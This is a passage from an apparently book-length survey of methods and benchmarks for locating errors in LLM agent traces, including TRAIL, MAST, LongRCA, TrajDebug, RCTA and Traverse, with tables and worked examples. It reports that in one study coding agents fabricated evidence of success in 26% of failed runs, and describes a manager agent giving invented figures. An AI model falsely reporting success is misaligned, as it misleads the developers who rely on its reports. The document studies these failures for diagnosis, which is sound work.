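AgentRx looks for the one failure a run couldn't recover from, but most traces contain several errors, and a developer may want to know about all of them. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labelled every error they found in 148 traces, 841 in total, or an average of 5.7 per trace. About four fifths of the traces come from a manager agent and a search agent answering web-research questions from the GAIA benchmark. The others come from a single agent fixing software bugs from SWE-bench.

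The annotators worked through each trace span by span, where a span is usually one call to a language model or a tool. For each error they recorded the span, the category, the evidence and the impact. Labelling and checking a trace took almost two hours.

The taxonomy has three main branches, which divide into groups and then into about 20 categories. Deshpande and colleagues drew most of the categories from earlier research on how language models and agents fail. Reasoning errors concern what the model writes or decides, such as inventing a result that a tool never returned. System execution errors arise in the agent's environment, such as a missing access key or a web page that no longer exists. Planning and coordination errors concern how the run proceeds, such as repeating a tool call that has already failed.

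One run can contain errors from several branches. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which agents had to find airflow figures for two devices in a YouTube series. The search agent searched poorly and kept calling its scrolling tool with invalid arguments. It never found the figures, but the manager answered "1325, 1250" anyway. The annotators labelled four kinds of error: poor information retrieval, a formatting error, resource abuse and a hallucination. Resource abuse belongs to the planning branch and the other three to reasoning.

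Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the 841 errors, and the annotators rated nearly 44% of the errors in that group as low impact. System execution errors are rare, but a failed connection can end a run. A developer who fixes the most common category first might therefore spend time on minor problems, such as missing tags, before reaching errors that can end a run.

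### The right place and the right category

Joint accuracy measures how often a diagnosis gives both the right span and the right category. Suppose a trace has five labelled errors and a judge reports four. Three of the reports give a span that contains an error, and two of those also have the right category. Under Madvil and colleagues' definitions, the judge's location accuracy is 3/4 and its joint accuracy is 2/4.

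Both measures are shares of the errors reported, so missed errors don't lower them. A judge that reported one obvious error and missed the other four would score 100%. Missed errors do lower category F1, but it doesn't account for location, so the measures are best read together.

In 2025, the best model on TRAIL was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a joint accuracy of 18.3% on the GAIA traces and 5.0% on the SWE-bench traces. Deshpande and colleagues reported a combined score of 11%, close to the unweighted average of the two, although most of the traces came from GAIA. Gemini's F1 was 0.70 for the goal deviation category, where an agent drifts from its task, but most of the models scored zero for context handling failures, where an agent loses track of earlier information.

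### Judging the parts and the whole separately

Madvil and colleagues, at the software company Deepchecks, divide the diagnosis into two parts. In the bottom-up part, a judge examines each model call or tool call, known as a span, separately. It rates, for example, whether the output follows the instructions, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether the tool did what the agent needed. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and a span fails if any rating is below a set threshold. By default, if one span fails, the agent that made the call and the whole run also count as failed.

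In the top-down part, the judge rates an agent's work as a whole. It checks whether the agent kept to its plan, used its tools efficiently, gathered the information it needed and answered the question. A language model then translates the low ratings and the judge's reasons into TRAIL's categories.

In the YouTube run, both the bottom-up and top-down parts caught the invented figures. The bottom-up part also caught the invalid arguments, and the top-down part also caught the poor search and the repeated calls. Neither would have found all four errors alone, because a single call can look reasonable even when it is the fifth attempt at something that isn't working.

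The table compares this framework with judges that read the whole trace at once. All figures are percentages.

| Method | GAIA, category F1 | GAIA, location | GAIA, joint | SWE-bench, category F1 | SWE-bench, location | SWE-bench, joint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 38.9 | 54.6 | 18.3 | 14.8 | 23.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 43.4 | 29.2 | 14.6 | 50.4 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
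| GPT-5.4, inside the framework | 54.7 | 82.3 | 61.6 | 69.8 | 86.0 | 63.8 |

Madvil and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the method of evaluation, not the model's ability. The comparison supports this, since the same model does far better inside the framework. But part of the gain in location accuracy may come from the software keeping track of where each error belongs. About 39% of the GAIA spans and 19% of the SWE-bench spans contain an error, so picking spans at random should give roughly those location accuracies. GPT-5.4 scored below that when it read whole traces, even though it was fairly good at naming the categories present. It probably noticed many errors but attached them to the wrong span. Inside the framework, it can't make that mistake at the level of single calls, because the software tracks which call the judge is reading.

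### How a team fails

TRAIL's categories apply to single spans, whereas MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, describes what went wrong in a multi-agent run as a whole. In the conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed MAST's 14 failure modes from a close analysis of 150 traces, and the expert annotators reached a kappa of 0.88. The full dataset has more than 1,600 traces from seven systems for building teams of agents. A language model can also apply the labels, and it agreed with the experts 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77 (*Ask Your Advisor*, 2026).

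The failure modes fall into three categories. System design issues include disobeying the task, repeating steps and not knowing when to stop. Inter-agent misalignment includes withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification. Task verification covers stopping too early and checking the result badly or not at all.

These labels are useful for comparing designs. *Ask Your Advisor* examines agents that can consult a stronger model. On SWE-bench, verification failures were common in every version. When the agent didn't decide for itself when to consult, many runs also failed because it ignored the advice. Adding an adviser can therefore create a new way to fail. However, an agent without an adviser can't fail this way, so having fewer such failures doesn't make it better.

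A failure mode label does not identify the step where the problem began or the reason for it. An agent labeled as ignoring advice may have done so because the message was too long or came too late, or because the agent had good reason to doubt it. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), a study of qualitative data analysis, classifies MAST as a summary of observed patterns that adds no interpretive explanation.

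A failure mode can predict task failure without causing it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to a different set of runs and found that verification failures strongly predicted task failure. But when a task fails, a check that should have caught the mistake has often failed too, so the correlation doesn't show that better checking would have prevented the failure.

The MAST list also reflects the systems it came from, in which agents typically share one process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep private information. Three MAST modes don't arise there: repeated steps, a lost conversation history and a conversation reset. Other modes take on a different meaning. For instance, an agent that withholds information from a teammate might be rightly protecting the person it works for.

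A trace can also omit faults in how agents share data. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 MAST traces for one type of conflict over shared data and found none, because the traces record conversations and tool calls instead of access to shared state.

### A graph instead of a list

In the earlier refund conversation, the request without the toaster led to the other two errors: the rejected second request and the refusal to take the toaster back. A flat list of the three errors would not show this link.

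*From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents such a run as a causal error graph. It distinguishes three things that other methods often call errors. An anomaly is an irregularity that did not contribute to the outcome, such as looking up the same order twice. An error is a deviation that did contribute. A failure is the bad outcome itself, which here is that the customer couldn't return the toaster.

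Every error in the graph is tied to an event in the trace and has one of eight mechanisms, such as planning, execution or omission. It also has one of three roles. A root error starts a chain, a propagated error results from an earlier one, and an amplifying error makes another worse. Arrows link errors to one another and to one of six types of failure, and every error must have a path to a failure. Anomalies stay outside the causal part of the graph.

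In the 100 annotated traces, only 33.2% of the 391 errors are roots, meaning errors that started a chain. A flat list would therefore include about three errors for every root. The traces also contain 253 anomalies, which a less careful method could count as errors.

Language models made the annotations. One agent drafted each graph, a second reviewed the trace independently, and agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 then revised the graph until neither objected. Yang and colleagues started with 150 failed runs and kept the 100 on which the agents agreed, so the most ambiguous cases are probably missing. The agents found no causal error in 15 of these 100, because they were given only the trace and not the reason the benchmark had scored the run as a failure.

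Eight human experts then annotated the same 100 traces. Under a lenient comparison that accepts different wording and partly matching events, the automatic graphs scored 71.5 out of 100 against theirs. Under an exact comparison, where errors had to match in both event and mechanism, the graphs scored 52.4 for errors but only 20.1 for the arrows showing which error caused which.

Building the graphs automatically is even harder. CEG-Agent, the method from the same paper, scored 51.6 on the lenient comparison and 20.5 on the exact one with Claude Opus 4.7. The coding agent Claude Code scored 49.6 and 19.3 with the same model and list of events. On the exact comparison, CEG-Agent scored 2.0 for arrows between errors. A developer could reasonably use its list of errors as a starting point, but should check any chain of causes by hand.

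### Errors among harmless exploration

An agent doing research will follow bad leads, and most of them do no harm. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces TELBench, a benchmark that tests whether a judge can distinguish this harmless exploration from real errors. It contains 1,000 traces, which average 12 spans each. A span here is a stretch of work toward one local goal, such as checking a source, so it is longer than a span in TRAIL.

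A span counts as an error if it introduces, relies on, worsens or finalizes an unsupported or mistaken judgment that affects the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes the agent recovers from don't count by themselves.

In one trace, an agent had to identify a snooker match from a set of clues. In span 1, it settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship before checking most of the clues. It then gathered the scores, called the match a strong candidate, and spent three spans investigating the referee. In span 7, it used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a clue about the loser, and in span 8 it finished with the wrong match. The annotators marked spans 1, 3, 7 and 8. Gathering the scores and checking the referee were sensible steps, even though the candidate was wrong. Most of the simpler judging methods marked only span 7, which contains the visible contradiction.

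Wang and colleagues propose DRIFT, a method that follows claims through the trace. It lists each claim the answer might depend on, along with the span that introduced it and the later spans that used it. It then checks whether anything in the trace supports the claim, and marks the spans where the agent commits to an unsupported claim or builds on one. For example, a player's name in a search query is only a guess, but it becomes a commitment when the agent starts to treat that player as the answer.

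Across four models, DRIFT raised the F1 for error spans from 22–34% to 48–55%. First-error accuracy rose from 10–16% to 20–24%, but never exceeded 12% on the 400 hardest traces. The judges therefore often found part of the chain but missed where it started. Every trace in TELBench contains at least one error, so these results don't show how often DRIFT would raise a false alarm on a clean run. This matters in practice because most of the successful runs in the larger collection of 2,790 traces behind the benchmark were clean (36.9% contained an error).

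### How fine the categories should be

The ProcessBench team judged a clean set of error types unworkable even for mathematics, and TRAIL shows some of the difficulty. It defines goal deviation as the system deviating from its task, and instruction non-compliance as the system doing something other than its task. Madvil and colleagues found a span with both labels for the same behaviour, answering from memory instead of using the search agent. The annotators rated the impact high under one label and medium under the other.

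Coarser categories wouldn't fix this case, because goal deviation is in the planning branch and instruction non-compliance is in the reasoning branch. Merging categories makes labels more stable only if it combines the ones that people confuse.

When reviewers checked 63 of TRAIL's traces, they changed the labels on only 5% to 6% of the spans. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement, but the reviewers were correcting existing labels, which is an easier test than assigning them independently. Some doubtful labels also remained after the review. Madvil and colleagues point to an agent that broadened its search after a narrow query found nothing. This was sensible, but the step is labeled "resource abuse".

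The categories in TELBench came from its errors. Three language models wrote free-form explanations of why each span was wrong, which Wang and colleagues condensed into 4,631 short reasons. A model grouped these in batches and merged the groups over several rounds. The researchers then set the boundaries by hand, leaving 18 faults in six families. They regard the families as the more stable level for comparing agents. This is plausible because faults that are easy to confuse often share a family. For example, failing to verify a source, misusing a source and committing to an unsupported claim all belong to evidence grounding. But the researchers argue for this stability without measuring agreement at each level.

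Categories written for a particular set of traces can produce quite consistent labels. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets users write their own codebook with suggestions from a model. On one set of question-answering runs, two models using the same codebook agreed on 91% of labels (kappa 0.82), though both could share the same misreading.

A coarse category mainly helps a developer see where to make the fix. Fixing a system execution error usually means changing a tool or server, while fixing a planning error may mean dividing the work differently. Where an error occurs in the workflow can also help. Wang and colleagues found errors in 2.9% of retrieval spans but in 60.5% of spans where the agent made a decision, which suggests adding a check before decisions. Part of this difference comes from their definition, though, which counts a search as harmless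 until the agent commits to what it found.

More detail doesn't always help an agent repair its own work. Yang and colleagues had a model retry the 100 failed tasks with different hints taken from the causal error graphs. The first hint only asked the model to try again. The others described the failed outcome, all the causal errors, or only the errors that seemed most likely to save the run if corrected. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

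| Hint | τ²-bench, 36 tasks | BrowseComp, 29 tasks | SWE-bench, 35 tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Try again | 28 | 2 | 5 |
| Failed outcome | 33 | 3 | 6 |
| All causal errors | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| Priority errors only | 30 | 5 | 3 |

On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the model could talk to the simulated customer again, and a description of the failed outcome helped most. On the research tasks in BrowseComp, the model had to rework its answer from the old trace without new searches, so it helped more to know which part of the reasoning was wrong. Each difference is only a few tasks, and on τ²-bench the model solved 28 of the 36 tasks without a diagnosis.

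## Long runs: when the mistake lies a hundred steps back

The median trace in Who&When has only 10 steps, but an agent that plans a trip or repairs a software project can take well over a hundred. In *LONGRCA BENCH*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 naturally occurring failed runs that average 156 steps. The median run continues for 48 steps after its root cause, and 28.4% continue for more than 100.

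The runs come from five existing benchmarks. TravelPlanner, where a team of agents plans a trip within a budget, supplied 685 of them. The others are 177 web tasks from WebArena Verified, 128 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro, 108 service tasks from VitaBench and 42 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.

### A nightly price taken for a total

Zhang and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest recorded step that introduces a decisive error that is relevant to the failure and still unrepaired when the run ends. Annotators therefore ignore mistakes that the agents later fixed and steps that only carry out or repeat an earlier mistake. If one agent gives another a faulty instruction and the second follows it, the root cause is the instruction. A checker that overlooks the mistake isn't the root cause under this definition, whereas TraceElephant can attribute the failure to the checker.

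In one 223-step run, a team of agents planned a three-day trip for one traveller on a budget of $1,200. At step 72, a search returned prices for several places to stay but didn't specify whether they were per night. The lodging agent recorded five candidates at steps 73 to 77 and treated each price as the total for two nights. The team chose a place listed at $317. The planner allocated what seemed to be left of the budget, and a checker approved it. Near the end, the manager corrected an arithmetic error in the allowance for food and activities, from $357 to $257, but left the lodging at $317.

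TravelPlanner's prices are per night, so the lodging cost $634. With $596 for flights, the trip came to $1,230 before meals. The final itinerary doesn't list a lodging price, so finding the mistake requires combining the flight prices, the record from over a hundred steps earlier, and TravelPlanner's pricing rule.

The annotators labelled step 73, the first of the five records. The place the team chose appears at step 74, so a judge that named step 74 would get no credit for exact step accuracy, although its answer would be at least as useful to a developer. It's also unclear whether correcting the price would have made the run succeed, because the benchmark's evaluator failed the itinerary on commonsense grounds and never ran its budget test. Some of LongRCA's root causes may therefore not be decisive in the strict sense that correcting them would turn failure into success.

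### The same judge on short and long runs

Zhang and colleagues tested five existing methods on Who&When and LongRCA, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. Three were the original Who&When methods: all at once, step by step, and binary search. The fourth, ECHO, organizes the trace at several levels of detail and takes a vote among several analyses. The fifth, FALAT, traces dependencies between decisions, messages and tool results. Exact step accuracy ranged from 30.4% to 36.4% on Who&When, but only from 2.8% to 13.2% on LongRCA.

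The longer runs could explain this, but the datasets also differ in their tasks, how the teams work and what counts as a step. In the travel run, a single output by the lodging agent counted as five steps. In a dataset that counted each output as one step, either step 73 or step 74 would have been a correct answer.

Accuracy doesn't fall steadily with run length within LongRCA either. The table gives each method's exact step accuracy, in percent, for runs of different lengths. RCTA is the method that Zhang and colleagues propose.

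| Steps in the run | RCTA | ECHO | All at once | Step by step | Binary search | FALAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10–63 | 34.8 | 27.9 | 21.4 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| 64–129 | 18.5 | 11.4 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 130–172 | 21.2 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 173–220 | 18.6 | 7.9 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 221–728 | 23.6 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Every method did best on the shortest runs. Beyond 129 steps there is little trend, and RCTA did better on the longest group than on the second shortest. The shortest group probably consists mostly of web and service tasks, which average 59 and 55 steps, while the other three sources average at least 166. The drop after the shortest group may therefore reflect the kind of task as much as the number of steps.

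A root cause near the end of a run isn't always easier to find. On VitaBench, the all-at-once method found 7.9% of the root causes with at most 17 steps after them, 40.0% of those with 18 to 34, and 11.4% of those with more than 34. The amount of text had a more consistent effect. On both TravelPlanner and VitaBench, all six methods did worse on runs in the top third by amount of text than on runs in the bottom third.

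Results on other datasets are also mixed. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear relation between length and accuracy on Who&When's assembled teams, but found that the very long Magentic-One traces were hard. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to identify the decisive step in several kinds of run. Six of the seven did better on customer-service runs averaging 29 steps than on Who&When's assembled teams, which average about 9, but none scored above 17.4% on SWE-bench Pro runs averaging 120 steps. Long runs seem harder overall, but the kind of task can matter more than a threefold difference in length.

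### Why reading in order fails

Suppose a judge using the step-by-step method wrongly flags 2% of sound steps and recognizes the decisive error 80% of the time. To find an error at step k, it must approve the k − 1 steps before it and then flag the right one:

P(k) = 0.98ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.8.

The judge has a 0.98⁷ × 0.8, or about 69%, chance of finding an error at step 8. For an error at step 100, the chance is 0.98⁹⁹ × 0.8, or about 11%. The judge is equally good at assessing each step in both cases, but it has many more chances to stop too early in the second. To do as well at step 100 as at step 8, it could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 700.

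This calculation assumes that every step before the decisive error is correct, which is often untrue. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every mistake in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.6 per run, although each run had only one decisive error. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the other mistakes. Another 31.4% persisted to the end, and 6.6% were never repaired but did no harm, such as a miscount that no later decision used.

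A judge that reads the steps in order and stops at the first mistake it flags can't take into account whether the agent repairs that mistake later. If the run contains one repaired mistake before step 100, and the judge flags it 80% of the time, its chance of finding the decisive error drops from 11% to about 2%. Better recognition of mistakes would make this worse, because a judge that caught every mistake would always stop at the repaired one.

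Qi and colleagues' method, TrajDebug, therefore follows each suspected mistake through the rest of the run. It first requires a quotation of the mistaken statement and of what it contradicts, such as an instruction or an earlier tool result. It then checks whether the agent repaired the mistake and whether the mistake had a lasting effect. It discards mistakes that had no visible effect or whose repair took no more than half the run. A longer repair may have left the agent too few steps to finish.

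TrajDebug identified the right step in 24.4% of 86 SWE-bench Pro runs, compared with 17.4% when the same model only read the trace. Without the check for repairs, TrajDebug scored 16.3%, so searching for mistakes didn't help on these runs unless the method could also discard the irrelevant ones. These differences are only six to seven runs, but they fit the explanation that long runs are hard partly because they contain many real mistakes that don't matter.

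### Finding the instruction behind the action

Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution (RCTA) starts by selecting evidence. It divides the trace into segments of up to 80 steps. The judge summarizes each segment, nominates suspicious steps, and combines the summaries into an outline of the run. A program ranks the nominated steps and retrieves the original text of up to 80 of them, so the judge doesn't have to rely on summaries for its final decision.

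The program then retrieves handoffs, the messages in which one agent instructs another. If a nominated step belongs to an agent that carries out or checks work, the program looks for the most recent earlier handoff to that agent. The judge compares the action with the instruction. It should name the handoff if the instruction already contained the error, or the agent's own step if the agent departed from a sound instruction. A final check rejects any answer that names a nonexistent agent or step and gives the judge one chance to correct it.

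In a 162-step software repair, for instance, one agent told another at step 27 to write a new parser but didn't tell it to connect the parser to the function that needed it. The problem became visible in the second agent's incomplete code, but the root cause was the first agent's incomplete instructions. In one comparison of six methods, each tested with four models, only RCTA found the root cause, and it did so with all four. Zhang and colleagues selected this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often RCTA has such an advantage.

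On the full benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RCTA identified the exact step in 24.1% of runs, compared with 13.2% for ECHO, the next-best method. It came within five steps in 37.4% of runs, and its average error was 38.6 steps. It identified the responsible agent in 51.1% of runs, but always choosing the agent most often responsible in each source would have scored 40.3%. Some of the remaining errors may reflect doubtful labels, since pairs of annotators initially chose the same step only 40.3% of the time.

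The researchers then removed RCTA's parts one at a time and tested each version on LongRCA-Mini, a fixed sample of 200 runs, 40 from each source.

| Version | Exact step accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Complete RCTA | 28.0% |
| Evenly spaced excerpts instead of selected evidence | 22.0% |
| No handoffs | 24.5% |
| No backward reasoning | 25.0% |
| No final check | 26.5% |

Every removal lowered accuracy, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for four comparisons. The sample could reliably detect only effects of at least about 9 to 10 points, so a smaller benefit from any part could easily go unnoticed. RCTA's answers also vary between repetitions. In three repetitions on 30 runs, it scored 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3%, and any two repetitions named the same step only 50% to 57% of the time.

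The handoff evidence seemed to help when a handoff was the root cause. In 41 such runs, RCTA scored 51.2% with the evidence and 24.4% without it. In 39 other runs that contained handoffs but had a different root cause, it scored 28.2% either way. Zhang and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, and it covers only the teams that repair software or work at the command line.

RCTA's selected evidence included the root cause in 63% of the 200 runs, but its final answer was correct in only 28%. The judge was often given the relevant step and chose a different one, so retrieving more of the right steps would solve only part of the problem.

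### Stronger judges and longer searches

A stronger model helps more when it reads the whole trace than when it uses RCTA. The next table gives exact step accuracy, in percent, on LongRCA-Mini.

| Judge | All at once | ECHO | RCTA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3.5 | 10.0 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.5 | 13.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.5 | 18.0 | 28.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0 | 20.5 | 31.5 |
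| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0 | 18.5 | 30.0 |

Reading everything at once was more than twice as accurate with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. RCTA found the root cause in a similar number of runs with each of the four strongest judges, differing by at most nine. FALAT depended much more on the judge, scoring 2.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18.0% with Kimi K3, so its poor result on the full benchmark partly reflects the judge model used there. In 56 of the 200 runs, none of the six methods found the root cause with any of these four judges.

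OpenAI has since released newer models, but a better model may still end its search too early. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that search a run's files with tools instead of receiving the whole trace at once. Its test set, MegaRCA-Mix, contains 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens, compared with 2,400 for Who&When's assembled teams. The judge must identify the kind of root cause, so the scores aren't comparable with LongRCA's step accuracy.

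The method, Continual Search, prompts the judge for a diagnosis and then tells it three times to challenge its answer by looking for evidence it hasn't examined. With Anthropic's Opus 4.8, this raised F1 from 0.471 to 0.608, while only asking the judge to reconsider its answer raised it to 0.479. With GPT-5.5, either request raised F1 from 0.356 to 0.569, so the gain didn't always depend on the instruction to search further.

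The median trace in TRAIL has 100,000 tokens. Opus 4.8, acting as the judge, had read about 20,000 tokens of evidence before its first answer. That total rose to about 24,000 if it then searched further and 21,000 if it only reconsidered its answer. Searching further raised its weighted F1 for the categories of error from 0.482 to 0.543, although it had still usually seen only a small part of the trace.

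Giving the judge more turns didn't help on short traces. It had already read most of the evidence in Who&When and in AgentRx's τ-bench runs, so further questions often made it abandon a correct answer. On TELBench, Continual Search raised Opus 4.8's accuracy at naming the earliest harmful span from 9.1% to 15.2%, a gain of only two of the 33 traces tested. Longer searches still mostly fail at the harder task of finding where an error began.

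### The mistake, the point of no return and the first sign

LongRCA shows how much activity follows a root cause but not how long the mistake remains repairable or hidden. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures both in 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, covering 89 command-line tasks, seven models and three agent frameworks. The models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both now old. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people independently reviewed each failed run before agreeing on the final labels.

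The annotators marked three steps in each run:

- **The decisive error** is the mistake that determined the eventual failure.
- **The point of no return** is the step after which the agent never made a correct recovery.
- **The first visible sign** is the first output that reveals something is wrong, if there is one.

The point of no return describes what the agent did, not what was possible. A different agent might have recovered from the same state.

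In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it tried to enter the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed that it had worked. By step 6, it had committed to building the site in the wrong folder. Its work seemed normal for the next 17 steps, until it tried to save the finished site to the repository at step 23 and got the first error message.

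Across all the failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps, the median decisive error occurred at step 7, the median point of no return at about step 12, and the median first sign at about step 16. The median window for repairing the mistake was only one step, even though the medians for the decisive error and the point of no return were about five steps apart.

Both figures can be right because the median of the differences needn't equal the difference between the medians. Suppose three runs have decisive errors at steps 2, 7 and 12, and points of no return at steps 12, 8 and 13. The medians are 7 and 12, which are 5 steps apart, but the repair windows are 10, 1 and 1 steps, with a median of 1. In the real data, 39.1% of the runs had no repair window, while 239 runs remained repairable for more than ten steps.

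The steps after the point of no return can mislead a judge even when they contain many error messages. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of all the steps taken after the point of no return. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually at or after that point. A judge that works backward from the end will therefore often come across the agent's mistaken diagnosis, or a false report of success, before the original mistake.

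Agents also recovered from at least one mistake in 71% of the successful runs, so mistakes alone don't distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in both groups. Agents responded to at least one of these signals in 92% of successful runs, but did so before the point of no return in 37% of failed runs. This supports TrajDebug's approach of checking what happened to a mistake afterward.

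How early the mistake comes may depend on how the agent works. In LongRCA's SWE-bench Pro runs, the root cause comes on average a quarter of the way through, which fits Zhao and colleagues' result. But Qi and colleagues found that decisive errors in their runs from the same benchmark often came in the middle or later, after the agent had explored the code. In LongRCA's teams, one agent diagnoses the bug and instructs another to fix it. The diagnosing agent was responsible for 79 of the 128 failures, so an early handoff may explain the difference.

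### A map of a coding run

Coding agents spend many steps reading files without changing anything. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to make long traces easier to search by arranging the steps in a tree. Reading a file or searching the code leaves the agent at the same point in the tree, while an edit or an installation starts a new branch. Each step has a short summary, so the judge can find suspicious branches before opening the original records.

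With three different models, CodeTracer reached an F1 of 46% to 48% at identifying the steps that contributed to a failure. Mini-CodeTracer, a simpler version without the tree, reached about 19%, and adding the tree produced most of the gain. With GPT-5, CodeTracer used about 31,000 tokens per run, compared with 58,500 when the model read the raw trace. F1 gives credit for finding any of the contributing steps, so these scores can't be compared with LongRCA's exact step accuracy.

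Li and colleagues report that CodeTracer's advantage over Mini-CodeTracer grows with run length, from 1.2 points on runs of up to 15 steps to 3.8 points on runs of 16 to 40 steps and 5.1 points on longer runs. These figures are inconsistent with the main results, which show an overall advantage of about 27 points, because the average across all runs must lie between 1.2 and 5.1 points.

The main results also divide the runs by difficulty. With GPT-5, CodeTracer's advantage over Mini-CodeTracer falls from 30.4 points on easy runs to 26.0 on hard ones, although the hard runs are generally longer. The relative advantage grows, from 2.4 times Mini-CodeTracer's score on easy runs to 2.8 times on hard ones, because Mini-CodeTracer's score drops by a larger proportion.

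## Software and science agents: detecting failure is easier than locating it

Traverse, a benchmark from September 2026, includes many of the runs that Li and colleagues collected for CodeTracer. It covers 2,518 runs by agents that repair software, carry out tasks with terminal commands, or analyse biological data. The software tasks come from several versions of SWE-bench, the terminal tasks from Terminal-Bench, and the science tasks from BixBench, a set of bioinformatics questions. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, produced the coding runs.

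The benchmark has 1,423 runs. For each run, a judge has to decide whether it contains a mistake and, if so, identify the first. Nobody planted the mistakes, and the runs are much shorter than those in LongRCA Bench.

| Domain | Runs with a mistake | Runs without one | Median length, runs with a mistake | Median position of the first mistake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Software | 306 | 294 | 23 steps | step 14 |
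| Terminal | 541 | 180 | 24 steps | step 7 |
| Science | 38 | 64 | 9.5 steps | step 2.5 |

### What counts as a mistake

Traverse counts an agent's thought or action as an error if it changes the course of the task, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and contributes to a bad outcome. For example, installing an old version of a library is an error if the agent has read that the task needs the new one, but not if it had no way of knowing. The environment's output never counts as an error. The first mistake is the earliest step that meets this definition.

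Li and colleagues' annotators worked backward from the failing test, repeatedly asking which earlier decision had led to the problem, and stopped when no earlier step contained an error. They had a reference solution and could check doubtful cases in the agent's environment. If a step was still ambiguous, such as a partly correct patch, they marked it as incorrect. This rule probably makes the labels more consistent, but it counts some harmless steps as mistakes.

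Traverse's annotators reached a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run went wrong and 0.73 on where it went wrong. Two language-model judges then sorted 6,967 mistakes into 88 fine categories and reached a kappa of only 0.30. Their agreement was between 0.66 and 0.83 on broader distinctions, such as ten families of error, so the researchers based their conclusions on these broader distinctions.

A first mistake isn't necessarily a decisive error, because many agents made one and still solved the task. In some failed runs, the annotators could not identify a first mistake.

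| Domain | Solved runs that contain a labelled mistake | Failed runs that contain none |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software | 44% | 50% |
| Terminal | 23% | 43% |
| Science | 4% | 28% |

In software, 44% of solved runs and 50% of failed runs contain a labelled mistake, so the label barely predicts the outcome. One reason may be that coding agents often try a patch, see a test fail and replace the patch. In the other two domains, mistakes are much more common in failed runs than in solved ones.

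Across all domains, 588 runs, or about 43% of the failures, have no single turning point. The researchers describe these failures as building up gradually. A method that attributes each failure to one step can't explain them.

### How errors spread

In software, a step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal use, the figures are 5.3% and 58.1%. A simple model of this is a chain with two states, correct and wrong. Let a be the chance of going wrong after a correct step and b the chance of staying wrong after a wrong one. In the long run, the chain must leave the wrong state as often as it enters it. If p is the share of wrong steps, then

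p(1 − b) = (1 − p)a, so p = a / (a + 1 − b).

For software this gives 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.596), or about 5%, and for terminal use 0.053 / (0.053 + 0.419), or about 11%. A run of wrong steps lasts 1 / (1 − b) steps on average, or 1.7 in software and 2.4 in terminal use.

The chain assumes that the next step depends only on whether the current one is wrong, and that a and b are constant within and across runs. In the runs that the researchers gathered to train a verifier, 4.3% of software steps and 10.9% of terminal steps are wrong, close to the predictions. This doesn't confirm the assumption, because any long record has nearly as many moves from correct to wrong steps as moves back, so the formula would hold even if the assumption were false.

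The share of runs with no errors is a better test. Terminal runs in the training data average 31 steps. If a run of that length starts with a correct step, its chance under the chain of staying correct throughout is 0.947³⁰, or roughly 20%. In the data, 55% of terminal runs are error-free. Variation in length or the way the researchers selected runs may explain some of the gap, but errors clearly concentrate in some runs.

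So one error causing the next can't explain the whole jump from 3.0% to 40.4%. Suppose half of all runs never go wrong, and in the other half each step has a 20% chance of being wrong, regardless of earlier steps. A step would then be wrong 20% of the time after a wrong step and 9% of the time after a correct one, even though no error caused another.

The jump is too large for this explanation alone, so wrong steps must also cluster within flawed runs. Terminal runs with errors contain about 7.5 wrong steps each. If these runs average about 35 steps, as in the benchmark, 22% of their steps are wrong, far below 58.1%. The same estimate for software is about 10%, against 40.4%.

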